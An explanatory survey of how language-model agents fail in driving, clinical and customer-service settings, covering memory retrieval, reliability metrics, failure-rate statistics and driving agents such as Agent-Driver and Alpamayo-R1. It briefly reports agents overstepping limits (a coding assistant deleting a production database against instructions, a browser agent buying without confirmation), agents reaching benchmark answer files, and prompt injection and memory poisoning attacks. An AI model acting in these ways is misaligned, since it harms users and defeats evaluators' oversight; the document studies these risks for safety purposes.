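# Safety and trustworthiness of language-model agents in driving, healthcare and dialogue

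## How a language-model agent works and what a safety-critical setting demands

A language-model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model receives a task, plans steps, calls outside software to carry one out, reads the result and acts again, until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. A large language model on its own only turns text into more text, but the loop turns some of that text into actions such as a database query, a payment or a steering command.

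*From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 108 papers from 2023 to 2025 on such systems, with uses ranging from software development and drug discovery to clinical support. In driving, healthcare and dialogue, a mistake can hurt someone directly. Developers are drawn to driving because a model with broad general knowledge may cope with a road situation that no engineer wrote a rule for. In clinical work, an agent lets a doctor or nurse query the health record in ordinary language instead of database code. In dialogue, one system can both talk with a customer and carry out the refund, booking change or cancellation they want.

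### The loop

Each cycle begins with an input, which *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes as either a user's query or feedback from the environment. The agent's software passes this input to the model, which outputs an action. Often the action is a tool call, a structured request containing the name of a tool and the values to send to it. Ordinary program code, rather than the model, carries out the request. The result is added to the model's input, and the next cycle starts.

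*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools. The model produces the plan from statistical patterns in its training data, without a sound logical derivation. A plan can therefore read well but have its steps in the wrong order, such as opening a record before checking who is asking for it.

### Retrieval and memory

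The model's parameters usually stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent needs a memory outside the model to learn from experience. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) study the common kind, a record of past tasks. The record consists of n pairs, (q₁, e₁) to (qₙ, eₙ), where q is a past request and e is the agent's execution, or what it did in response.

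When a new request q arrives, the agent looks for the stored requests most like it. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, converts the requests so that texts with similar meanings give lists pointing in similar directions. A usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

sim(q, qᵢ) = E(q) · E(qᵢ) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(qᵢ)‖)

Here E is the encoder. The agent takes the K pairs with the highest similarity and places them before the model as worked examples. In the notation of Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, a study of memories that an attacker has tampered with, the model then chooses its action as follows (slightly simplified):

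a = LLM(q, C)

C stands for the K retrieved cases. From the second step on, the input also includes the earlier actions and their results, so a misreading at step two is still in the input at step five.

K is usually small. Xiong and colleagues tested EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, with four retrieved cases per question. They tested AgentDriver, which predicts a car's trajectory, with one. The similarity formula compares only the requests, so a stored case can match the new request almost word for word and still contain a wrong answer.

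In the same experiments, the researchers gave EHRAgent 2,392 questions and AgentDriver 2,000 driving scenes, started each agent with a small stock of correct cases, and varied which finished runs were saved to memory. With memory left unchanged, EHRAgent's accuracy was 16.9 percent and AgentDriver's success rate was 40.5 percent. Saving every run lowered these to 13.0 and 32.5 percent, while saving only the runs that matched the known right answer raised them to 38.9 and 50.9 percent. When a language model chose which runs to save, EHRAgent did better than with unchanged memory, at 31.4 percent, but AgentDriver did worse, at 37.0 percent.

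Xiong and colleagues attribute the pattern to "experience-following". The more closely a new request resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, including its errors. Most of their runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The strict filter is also a best case because it relied on an answer key, which a hospital doesn't have when a query arrives.

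Deleting a bad record may not fix the problem either. Some agents store general lessons drawn from past runs as well as the runs themselves. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistaken lesson can shape later runs and lead the agent to draw the same lesson from them, even if someone has deleted the original. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later lessons, which is consistent with this cycle but does not prove it.

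### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a nurse asks a hospital agent for the next dose of drug X for a patient with worsening kidney function and identifies the patient by bed number. If two patients swapped beds that morning, the agent can do every later step correctly and still have the wrong patient.

The agent searches its memory and, with K = 4, finds four earlier questions about drug X. Three concern patients with healthy kidneys, because most patients on the ward had healthy kidneys and the wording is nearly identical. In the fourth, the agent got the dose wrong and nobody noticed. The agent then gives the model all four as examples to follow.

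The model writes a plan to fetch the patient's weight and latest kidney result, look up the hospital's dosing rule, and calculate the dose. It can make an error at this stage by leaving out a step. This plan doesn't include a check of the patient's other medicines, and nothing in the four examples suggested that it should.

The agent then makes its first tool call, a request to the records database with a patient number, a test name and a date range. If the range is too wide, the database returns several results and the model may read the oldest. If the test name is slightly incorrect, the database may return nothing, and the model can take the empty result to mean that nothing is wrong. The returned records can also be faulty. For example, a laboratory value may be in an unexpected unit, or a colleague may have copied a note forward from last week.

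With these results in its input, the model looks up the dosing rule and calls a calculator. The calculator gets the arithmetic right, but if the model sends it an outdated kidney value, the dose will be wrong. A nurse may spot the old date if the agent shows the values behind the dose, but if the agent has permission to place the order, the wrong dose goes to the pharmacy.

### Why an agent differs from a chatbot

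Su and colleagues distinguish a language model alone, which affects the world only through text, from an agent, which manipulates its environment directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists three failures in real use that include harm through both text and direct action. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

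The bad advice did damage only if somebody followed it. That gives some protection, but not much when the reader is a patient who cannot judge the answer. The deletion and the purchase did damage without anyone having to read an answer and act on it.

Some actions also cannot be undone. A company can restore a database if it kept a backup, but nobody can reverse a collision or take back a drug that a patient has received. Dantas and colleagues add that harm can build up over a plan whose steps each look plausible, so it is hard to catch by checking one step at a time.

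The other difference is that an agent reads web pages, documents, tool results and messages from strangers, which often nobody has checked. The model receives all of this as text in the same input as the genuine request, and it cannot reliably tell information from instructions. It may therefore follow a sentence in a referral letter as if it were a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

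### Safety, security, reliability and trustworthiness

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a function as safety-critical if its failure when needed would result in a catastrophic condition, which for an airliner means two or more deaths. A broader definition is more useful for roads and hospitals, under which a setting is safety-critical if a wrong action or a failure to act can injure or kill someone.

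The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety, in an overview of its industrial standard IEC 61508, as "freedom from unacceptable risk", where risk combines how often a harmful event happens with how severe it is. Reliability means that the agent behaves consistently from run to run, holds up under small changes and fails in ways that people can foresee. Rabanser and colleagues have developed metrics for each of these properties, covering natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks. Security means that the agent withstands someone who is trying to make it fail. Trustworthiness is the loosest of the four terms. An agent is trustworthy for a given job if people have good evidence for relying on it in that job, and that evidence has to cover safety, security and reliability.

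The dose agent can have one of these properties and lack another. If it gives every patient the standard adult dose, it is consistent but unsafe for children. If it answers a question one day and declines the same question the next, it is unreliable, and whether it is also unsafe depends on what the ward does when it gets no answer. It may also pass every ordinary test and still follow an instruction that someone planted in a patient's record.

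Rabanser and colleagues define "safety" more narrowly than the IEC, as how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are when it does. They exclude this measure from their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining one percent.

### Failure targets in older fields

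In aviation, the more severe a failure is, the less often it is allowed to happen. The FAA limits a catastrophic failure condition to on the order of one occurrence per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from the general goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that total.

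Industrial plants use a different unit, dangerous failures per demand, for protective functions that rarely have to act, such as a valve that must open when the pressure in a vessel rises. IEC 61508 grades these functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. In the IEC's own example, an unprotected hazard would kill one person about every ten years, and a SIL 1 function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 stretches this to about 800 years. A table reprinted by the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the limits for each level in failures per demand. For functions that work continuously, *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour as the lowest rate that can be claimed. It also gives a figure for how often an operator fails to take the correct action when a safety function depends on that action.

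Agent benchmarks mostly report the percentage of tasks completed. For example, Wang and colleagues tested their own memory design with Gemma-4-31B and reported success rates of 97.3 percent on simulated household tasks and 54.1 percent on simulated science tasks. The table restates these results in terms of failures.

| System | What the figure counts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, major failure (FAA) | Per flight hour | At most about 1 in 100,000 |
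| Aircraft, hazardous failure (FAA) | Per flight hour | At most about 1 in 10 million |
| Aircraft, catastrophic failure (FAA) | Per flight hour | At most about 1 in 1 billion |
| Protective function, SIL 1 (Pepperl+Fuchs) | Dangerous failures per demand | At most 1 in 10 |
| Protective function, SIL 4 (Pepperl+Fuchs) | Dangerous failures per demand | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Human operator (HSE) | Failures to act correctly per demand | 1 in 10 typically, 1 in 100 at best |
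| Agent, household tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Failed tasks | 2.7 in 100 |
| Agent, science tasks (Wang and colleagues) | Failed tasks | 45.9 in 100 |

The household agent's failure rate is not comparable to the SIL 1 limit, even though the number falls within it, because SIL figures count only dangerous failures and a failed benchmark task may be harmless. The units also differ. An agent that chose a trajectory once a second would make 3,600 choices an hour, so if 99.9 percent of them were right, it would still make three or four wrong choices every hour.

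Benchmarks are also too small to support the stricter targets. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks and one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, has 165 tasks in the version they ran. A perfect score on it would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 2 percent. Supporting a claim of one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, drawn from conditions like those of real use.

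A longer test would still leave the problem of systematic failures. The IEC distinguishes these failures, which come from a wrong specification, a software error or a human mistake, from random hardware failures, which come from wear. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which faulty specification was the primary cause in 44 percent. An agent's errors look mostly systematic. If the model misreads a certain kind of laboratory report, a second copy of the same model is likely to misread it too, so adding a backup copy helps much less than adding a spare for a pump that may wear out. For the same reason, the FAA uses probabilities to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it. It also requires designers to assume that any single element will fail, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic.

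An agent that places drug orders without any safeguard breaks that rule, whatever its score. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person reviews the assistant's work, and the HSE figures suggest how much that review helps, though they describe plant operators and can only illustrate the effect in a hospital. If the dose agent errs once in 50 answers and the nurse who reviews them misses one error in ten, one answer in 500 is wrong and goes uncaught, assuming the nurse's lapses are unrelated to the agent's errors. They may well be related, since a wrong answer that looks just like the last hundred right ones is especially easy to miss.

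## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

An agent with an average success rate of 90 percent might answer nine kinds of request correctly every time and always get the tenth wrong, or it might have a 90 percent chance of getting any request right. A hospital can avoid using the first agent for the kind of request it gets wrong. It can't do this with the second, because a nurse could ask the same question twice and get a wrong answer only the second time.

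Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve metrics to tell such agents apart. They group the metrics under four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power, cars and other industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Safety here means only how often and how badly an agent breaks its constraints. They measure predictability by how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

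### Consistency and repeated success

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each of T tasks several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. They then average one expression over the tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

The expression comes from the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

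The score is 0.8², or 0.64, at p = 0.9 and (−0.8)², also 0.64, at p = 0.1. An agent that usually fails can therefore score the same as one that usually succeeds. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, this small Anthropic model solved only 20.5 percent of a set of customer-service tasks, yet its outcome consistency was 0.76, largely because it failed the same tasks repeatedly.

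The researchers ran each task only five times. An agent whose true success rate on a task is 0.9 will pass all five runs 59 percent of the time and score a perfect 1. Its expected score is therefore 0.71, whereas its true success rate would give 0.64. Scores from the team's preprint are not comparable with the current ones. According to the team's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with both passed and failed runs, and outside readers spotted the error.

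Two other measures complete the consistency score. Trajectory consistency compares the types and order of the agent's actions across runs. Resource consistency compares the runs' cost and time. Agents chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. That may not matter in a web search, but it would matter if a hospital agent sometimes read the allergy list only after prescribing a drug.

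A more direct measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the average over tasks is:

pass^k = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ

If an agent solves each task with probability p = 0.9, its chance of solving a task eight times in a row, or pass^8, is 0.9⁸, about 0.43. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth has the same average accuracy, but its pass^8 is 0.9. Another measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works, but it is the wrong measure for dosing a patient, who receives only one dose.

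Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend this all-of-k reporting and say a run should count as a success only if the agent also left its stored records correct and caused no side effects.

### Robustness and predictability

Rabanser and colleagues measure fault robustness as a ratio:

R = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

One test reruns the tasks with tool calls failing at a probability of 0.2, for example through timeouts or error responses. The score is the agent's success rate with these failures divided by its success rate without them, so an agent that drops from 80 to 72 percent scores 0.9, as does one that drops from 20 to 18 percent. Two more ratios measure the effects of changing the format of the tools and their data, and of rewording the instructions without changing their meaning.

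The ratio counts only right answers. If a laboratory database times out, one agent may stop and tell the nurse, while another may invent a potassium value. Both lose the same credit because neither completes the task, but only the second puts the patient in danger.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Calibration measures whether these ratings match the success rate, so that tasks rated 80 succeed about 80 percent of the time. Discrimination measures whether the agent gives higher ratings to tasks it got right than to those it got wrong, and a score of about 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that rates every task 70 and succeeds 70 percent of the time is well calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check.

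The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score follows a standard definition of risk:

S = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation)

A violation is a breach of one of the task's rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent or refunding the wrong amount. Severity is scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, identifies violations and rates their severity from the record of each run, so the score depends on that model's reliability.

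The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because including it could raise the score of an agent that occasionally causes disasters. For example, an agent that causes a disaster in one run out of 100 has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. If its other three scores average 0.84, including safety would raise its overall score to 0.88.

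The safety score alone can also hide a severe violation. Four minor violations in 100 runs give 0.99, the same score as one severe violation, because 0.04 × 0.25 equals 0.01 × 1. Pan and colleagues use the same formula and warn that harm from agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A hospital would therefore need the count of severe violations as well as the score. Rabanser and colleagues propose treating safety as a hard constraint, so that gains elsewhere cannot offset any drop in it.

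### What the 15 models scored

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

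They also had to repair their GAIA setup. Agents could open a file that contained the answers, and in many cases had gone directly to a website that hosted a copy. The team removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites that hosted them. For models that allow it, they set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Real users may need more randomness, so the published scores may be too high.

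The paper's main finding is that two years of model releases brought only "small improvements" in reliability. The τ-bench figures for individual models come from the Claude 3 Haiku page and Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages.

| τ-bench, 26 airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
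| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Claude 3 Haiku's safety score is low because 64 percent of its runs contained a violation. GPT-5.5 was much more accurate than GPT-5.2 but had violations in slightly more of its runs, 6.4 percent compared with 5.1 percent. With so few tasks, this difference in violation rates could be due to chance. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models.

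Agents have improved less on GAIA. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8 percent on that benchmark and a reliability of 0.79, with consistency at only 0.61. When the instructions were reworded, five of the 15 agents lost more than a quarter of their correct answers on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools gives agents fewer ways to make mistakes, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different search.

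Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rises from 16.7 percent for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1 percent for GPT-5.5, and reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.84. Both models score 0.72 on consistency. Robustness rises from 0.92 to 0.96 and predictability from 0.43 to 0.82, so nearly all of the gain in reliability comes from predictability.

Reliability has improved less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller when each is measured by its distance from a perfect score rather than by the raw score. GPT-5.5 fails 29 percent of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 83 percent, a reduction by a factor of 2.9. GPT-5.5 falls 0.16 short of perfect reliability and Claude 3 Haiku 0.31, a reduction by a factor of 1.9.

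### Whether capability brings reliability with it

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure, even if more capable agents make fewer mistakes, because two agents with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways. They accept that an agent that is right 100 percent of the time is also perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from that point.

The tracker's figures support the reply more than this answer does, because more capable agents are generally more reliable by the researchers' own measure. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. An increase of ten points in accuracy is associated with an increase of 0.026 in reliability.

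But part of that correlation is built into the formula. An agent that reports 90 percent confidence after every task would have a predictability score of 0.32 at 16.7 percent accuracy and 0.76 at 71.1 percent. The score more than doubles although the agent is no better at recognizing its own mistakes. In *New Paper*, a post introducing the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they designed the metrics so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise reliability, but the predictability score doesn't meet that aim.

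Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, is a fairer test because constant confidence earns no credit. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, it rises from 0.41 to 0.72 on τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks, but only from 0.73 to 0.76 on GAIA's open-ended questions.

Outcome consistency also correlates only loosely with accuracy, at about 0.43. The researchers found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists two agents with nearly equal reliability scores, 0.82 and 0.84, but the first has an accuracy of 25.7 percent and the second 79.2 percent, which makes the second far more useful.

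The reply is partly right, because more capable agents fail less often, which directly benefits a user who cares only about getting right answers. If accuracy on every task rises from 90 to 99 percent, the chance of eight successes in a row rises from 43 to 92 percent. But greater capability doesn't reliably make the remaining failures easier to foresee, which matters as long as there are many of them.

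The post sets the accuracy threshold for agents that act alone in high-stakes settings at 99.9 to 99.999 percent. The most accurate of the 15 agents in the tracker averages 80 percent, so it would have to fail 200 times less often to reach even the lower figure. The weakest agent fails only about four times as often as the most accurate one.

The researchers acknowledge that they may be wrong. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and they had not yet tested the newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, when they updated the tracker.

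### Long tasks

An agent with a high success rate per step can still fail many of its tasks. If a task requires 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the agent completes the task 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete 99 percent of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

If an agent has a 0.99 chance of getting each of 20 steps right, multiplying these chances gives it about an 82 percent chance of getting them all right. This method is exact if 0.99 is the chance that a step goes right when all earlier steps have gone right. It can be wrong if 0.99 is an average over all steps in many runs, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent identifies the wrong patient at the start of one run in 100, gets all 20 steps of that run wrong, and makes no other errors. Its average step accuracy is still 99 percent, but 99 percent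 of its runs succeed, not 82. The success rate can also be lower than 82 percent, for example if the 0.99 comes from short tests and the agent makes more errors as its input grows longer.

A second agent that checks the first also helps less when the two tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 10 percent of errors, together they miss 1 percent when their misses are independent, but still 10 percent when they miss the same ones. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

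An agent can also recover from errors. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the failure rate per step falls from 1 to 0.5 percent and the 20-step task succeeds 90 percent of the time. Recovery is possible only if the agent can detect the mistake and somebody can reverse the action. Most of the 15 models coped well with timeouts and error messages, which make the problem obvious. A laboratory result from the wrong patient is harder to detect because it looks like any other result.

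METR, a research organization that tests AI models, describes performance on long tasks with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR reports horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 percent. People usually quote the 50 percent horizon, the length at which the model fails half of the tasks.

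If the risk of a mistake that makes the task fail is the same in every minute, the 80 percent horizon is the 50 percent horizon multiplied by ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third of it. A model with a 50 percent horizon of four hours would then have an 80 percent horizon of about 77 minutes, and it would reach 99 percent success only on tasks of about three and a half minutes or less. Real tasks don't carry a constant risk. If success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is wider.

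### Proving that failures are rare

The limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, after n independent tests without a failure, comes from a short calculation. If an agent's true failure rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A perfect score on the 26 τ-bench tasks would only show that the failure rate is below about 11 percent. Running each task five times isn't equivalent to running 130 different tasks, because the repeats don't test any requests outside the set.

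A hospital that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests if the agent never fails, and about 47,000 if it fails once. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests on average has only a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. Even an agent that fails a tenth as often still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once.

At 100 requests a day, 30,000 tests would take 300 days. If the developer replaces the model or changes the instructions during that time, the earlier results may no longer apply. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs evidence from the exact configuration in use, and that any change requires new tests of whatever it affects.

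They also suggest accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, such as broken tools or corrupted memory. This finds faults much sooner than testing on ordinary requests. Testers can use the results to estimate the failure rate in real use only if they also know how often those conditions occur there.

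## Driving agents: from camera images to a trajectory

A conventional self-driving system works in three stages. Perception software finds the cars, pedestrians and lane markings around the vehicle. Prediction software estimates where the cars and pedestrians will go. Planning software then chooses a trajectory, which is a list of positions for the vehicle to reach over the next few seconds. The vehicle follows the start of that trajectory until the system computes a new one from fresh sensor data.

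In *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2023) argued that this pipeline lacks common sense. Their example is a ball that bounces into a quiet street. A human driver slows down because a child may be running after it, but a planner that reacts only to detected objects keeps its speed until the child comes into view. They proposed Agent-Driver, in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2023, controls the three stages. The model is long out of date, but the design is still worth studying because each part does one job and leaves a written record. Xiong and colleagues also used Agent-Driver as the driving agent in their memory experiments.

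### Agent-Driver step by step

Agent-Driver uses a version of GPT-3.5 that works only with text, so four neural networks process the sensor data first. They detect objects, predict their paths, estimate which patches of ground will be occupied, and map the lanes and road edges. A library of more than 20 functions turns their output into short messages, such as one giving a car's position as 9.56 meters ahead and 4.36 meters to the right. For each network, the language model decides whether to request that kind of information and, if so, which functions to call. When Mao and colleagues removed this choice and supplied everything, the input roughly doubled in length and planned collisions became slightly more frequent. The choice also adds a way to fail, because the model may wrongly skip the map information and plan without the location of the road edges.

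The agent then consults two memories. One holds traffic rules and warnings in plain text. The other holds past scenes from the training data, each with the trajectory that the human driver took. A search program scores every stored scene i against the present one:

Sᵢ = λ₁(e · eᵢ) + λ₂(g · gᵢ) + λ₃(h · hᵢ)

Here e describes the car's own motion, g its goal (such as going straight ahead), h its recent path, and the λs are weights. The language model reads the highest-scoring scenes and picks the one most like the present. The formula doesn't include other road users, so two scenes in which the car moves identically get the same score even if a pedestrian is crossing in only one of them, and the language model has to detect the difference.

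Next, the model writes down the objects that matter and their likely effects. In one published example, it lists a pedestrian about 19 meters ahead crossing from right to left, and notes a possible collision at the current speed. It then selects one of 31 driving plans, each combining a maneuver with a change of speed. In the example, it chooses to move forward and decelerate.

A second copy of GPT-3.5, which the researchers had trained further on human driving, writes the trajectory as text, giving six positions at half-second intervals. In the pedestrian example, the positions are 2.47, 4.84, 7.10, 9.25, 11.29 and 13.22 meters ahead, so the car slows from about 4.9 to 3.9 meters per second and stays well short of the pedestrian. The trajectory from the past drive the agent retrieved is similar, starting at 2.49 meters and ending at 12.26. One example can't show that the agent copies past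 drives, but the similarity is consistent with the "experience-following" that Xiong and colleagues measured. An attacker who plants false drives in the memory can exploit this tendency.

Finally, ordinary code checks for collisions. It places the car at each of the six positions and looks for an obstacle within a safety margin on the occupancy map. If it finds one, it replaces the planned trajectory τ̂ with the trajectory τ that minimizes this cost:

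C(τ) = λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂F(τ)

The first term keeps the new trajectory close to the old one, and F grows as the car gets nearer to obstacles. Because the formula balances the two terms, the trajectory that minimizes it may still pass too close to an obstacle. The check also relies on the same perception networks as the plan, so if they miss a pedestrian, neither the plan nor the check will account for that pedestrian.

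Mao and colleagues tested the parts by removing them one at a time, using versions trained on a tenth of the data. With every part except the collision check, the collision rate against recorded traffic was 0.35 percent. Removing the memory of past drives raised it to 0.42 percent, and removing the written reasoning raised it to 0.38 percent. Adding the collision check, which contains no language model, lowered it to 0.23 percent, the largest single gain.

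Some of Agent-Driver's reported failures also begin in perception. In one scene, the detection network misjudged which way a bus was facing, and Agent-Driver planned to accelerate when it should have slowed down. The language model could not catch the error because its only information about the bus was a line of text.

### Models that go from images to a trajectory

Most newer systems are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images directly and output a driving action or trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that the company trained and tested on recordings from a fleet that had driven for 80,000 hours in 25 countries.

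Alpamayo-R1 receives images from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with the car's recent motion. A vision encoder converts the images into tokens, the units a language model processes. The language model then writes a short explanation of about 40 tokens, for example that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. NVIDIA calls this explanation a "chain of causation" because it is supposed to link a decision to causes visible in the scene.

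The trajectory comes last and depends on everything before it, including the explanation. Instead of writing coordinates as text, a separate decoder starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five steps until they form a plausible path, a method known as flow matching. The result is 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is how sharply the car turns. In simplified form, the car's speed v and heading θ then follow from:

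vᵢ₊₁ = vᵢ + aᵢΔt

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ + κᵢvᵢΔt

The car's positions follow from its speed and heading, so the path can't jump sideways, as a list of text coordinates can.

This design removes the text bottleneck that hid the bus from Agent-Driver's language model, but it also removes the list of detected objects that let the researchers trace the error to the bus's heading. A person can read only the explanation, which the model itself generates.

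Recent driving agents still use tools and memory. *AgentThink* (2025) describes a vision-language model trained to call driving tools from a library modeled on Agent-Driver's. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), the model checks a short-term memory of the current scene, retrieves similar past drives where they would help, and calls tools for whatever is still missing. The system in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) stores its earlier explanations as timestamped notes, such as one from 6.4 seconds ago that it was stopping for a red light. Such notes can help a car keep track of a cyclist now hidden behind a van, but a mistaken note may cause later errors.

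### What language models do in and around cars

Language models do much of their work for self-driving cars during development, before the car drives. They label data, as in NVIDIA's set of 700,000 video segments with explanations, which the company built by combining automatic labeling with human work. GPT-4o wrote first drafts of the tool-using explanations that trained AgentThink. Language models also grade other models during training. Some research groups use a large model only as a teacher for a smaller planner, which runs in the car and contains no language model.

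Language models invent test scenes for simulation. In *BENCH2ADVLM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked driving models what they saw, what might happen next and what they would do. A general-purpose model combined the answers into descriptions of dangerous situations, which the researchers used to generate 220 simulated scenarios. A language model may also serve as the car's voice assistant, which carries different risks.

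Direct control of the vehicle is at an earlier stage. NVIDIA's researchers installed Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle and report that it handled complex urban traffic without human intervention. Their account of the road tests shows one intersection and doesn't state how far the car drove. They present the model as a step toward Level 4 autonomy, in which a car drives itself within set limits without needing a person ready to take over. Zhang and colleagues' physical tests used small robots on a model road. These tests support the conclusion that a language model can run fast enough to control a car and can drive in a supervised trial, but they aren't evidence that one steers cars in commercial service in 2026.

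### Answers that don't come from the image

A model that describes a road scene may be reporting what the camera shows or what road scenes usually contain. Researchers call an answer grounded if it depends on the image. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee grounded answers, because it rewards the model for producing likely text, and "following the car ahead" is a likely description of almost any drive.

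NVIDIA's researchers found such errors in their own model. At one construction site, an early version of Alpamayo-R1 wrote fluently that the car was following a red car on a wet road and wasn't reacting to any obstacle, but it left out the barriers in the car's path. After further training, its description included the barriers and the car's move to the right. NVIDIA also tested the underlying vision-language model on LingoQA, a public set of questions about driving scenes. It scored 66.2 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, but still got about a third wrong. The score doesn't separate questions the model misread from those it answered without using the image. A tester could do so by repeating each question with the image blanked out and checking whether the answer changes.

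Wrong answers can lead to wrong actions. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) first ran three driving models in simulation without attacks to establish a baseline. The models recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8, 5.1 and 6.3 percent of frames.

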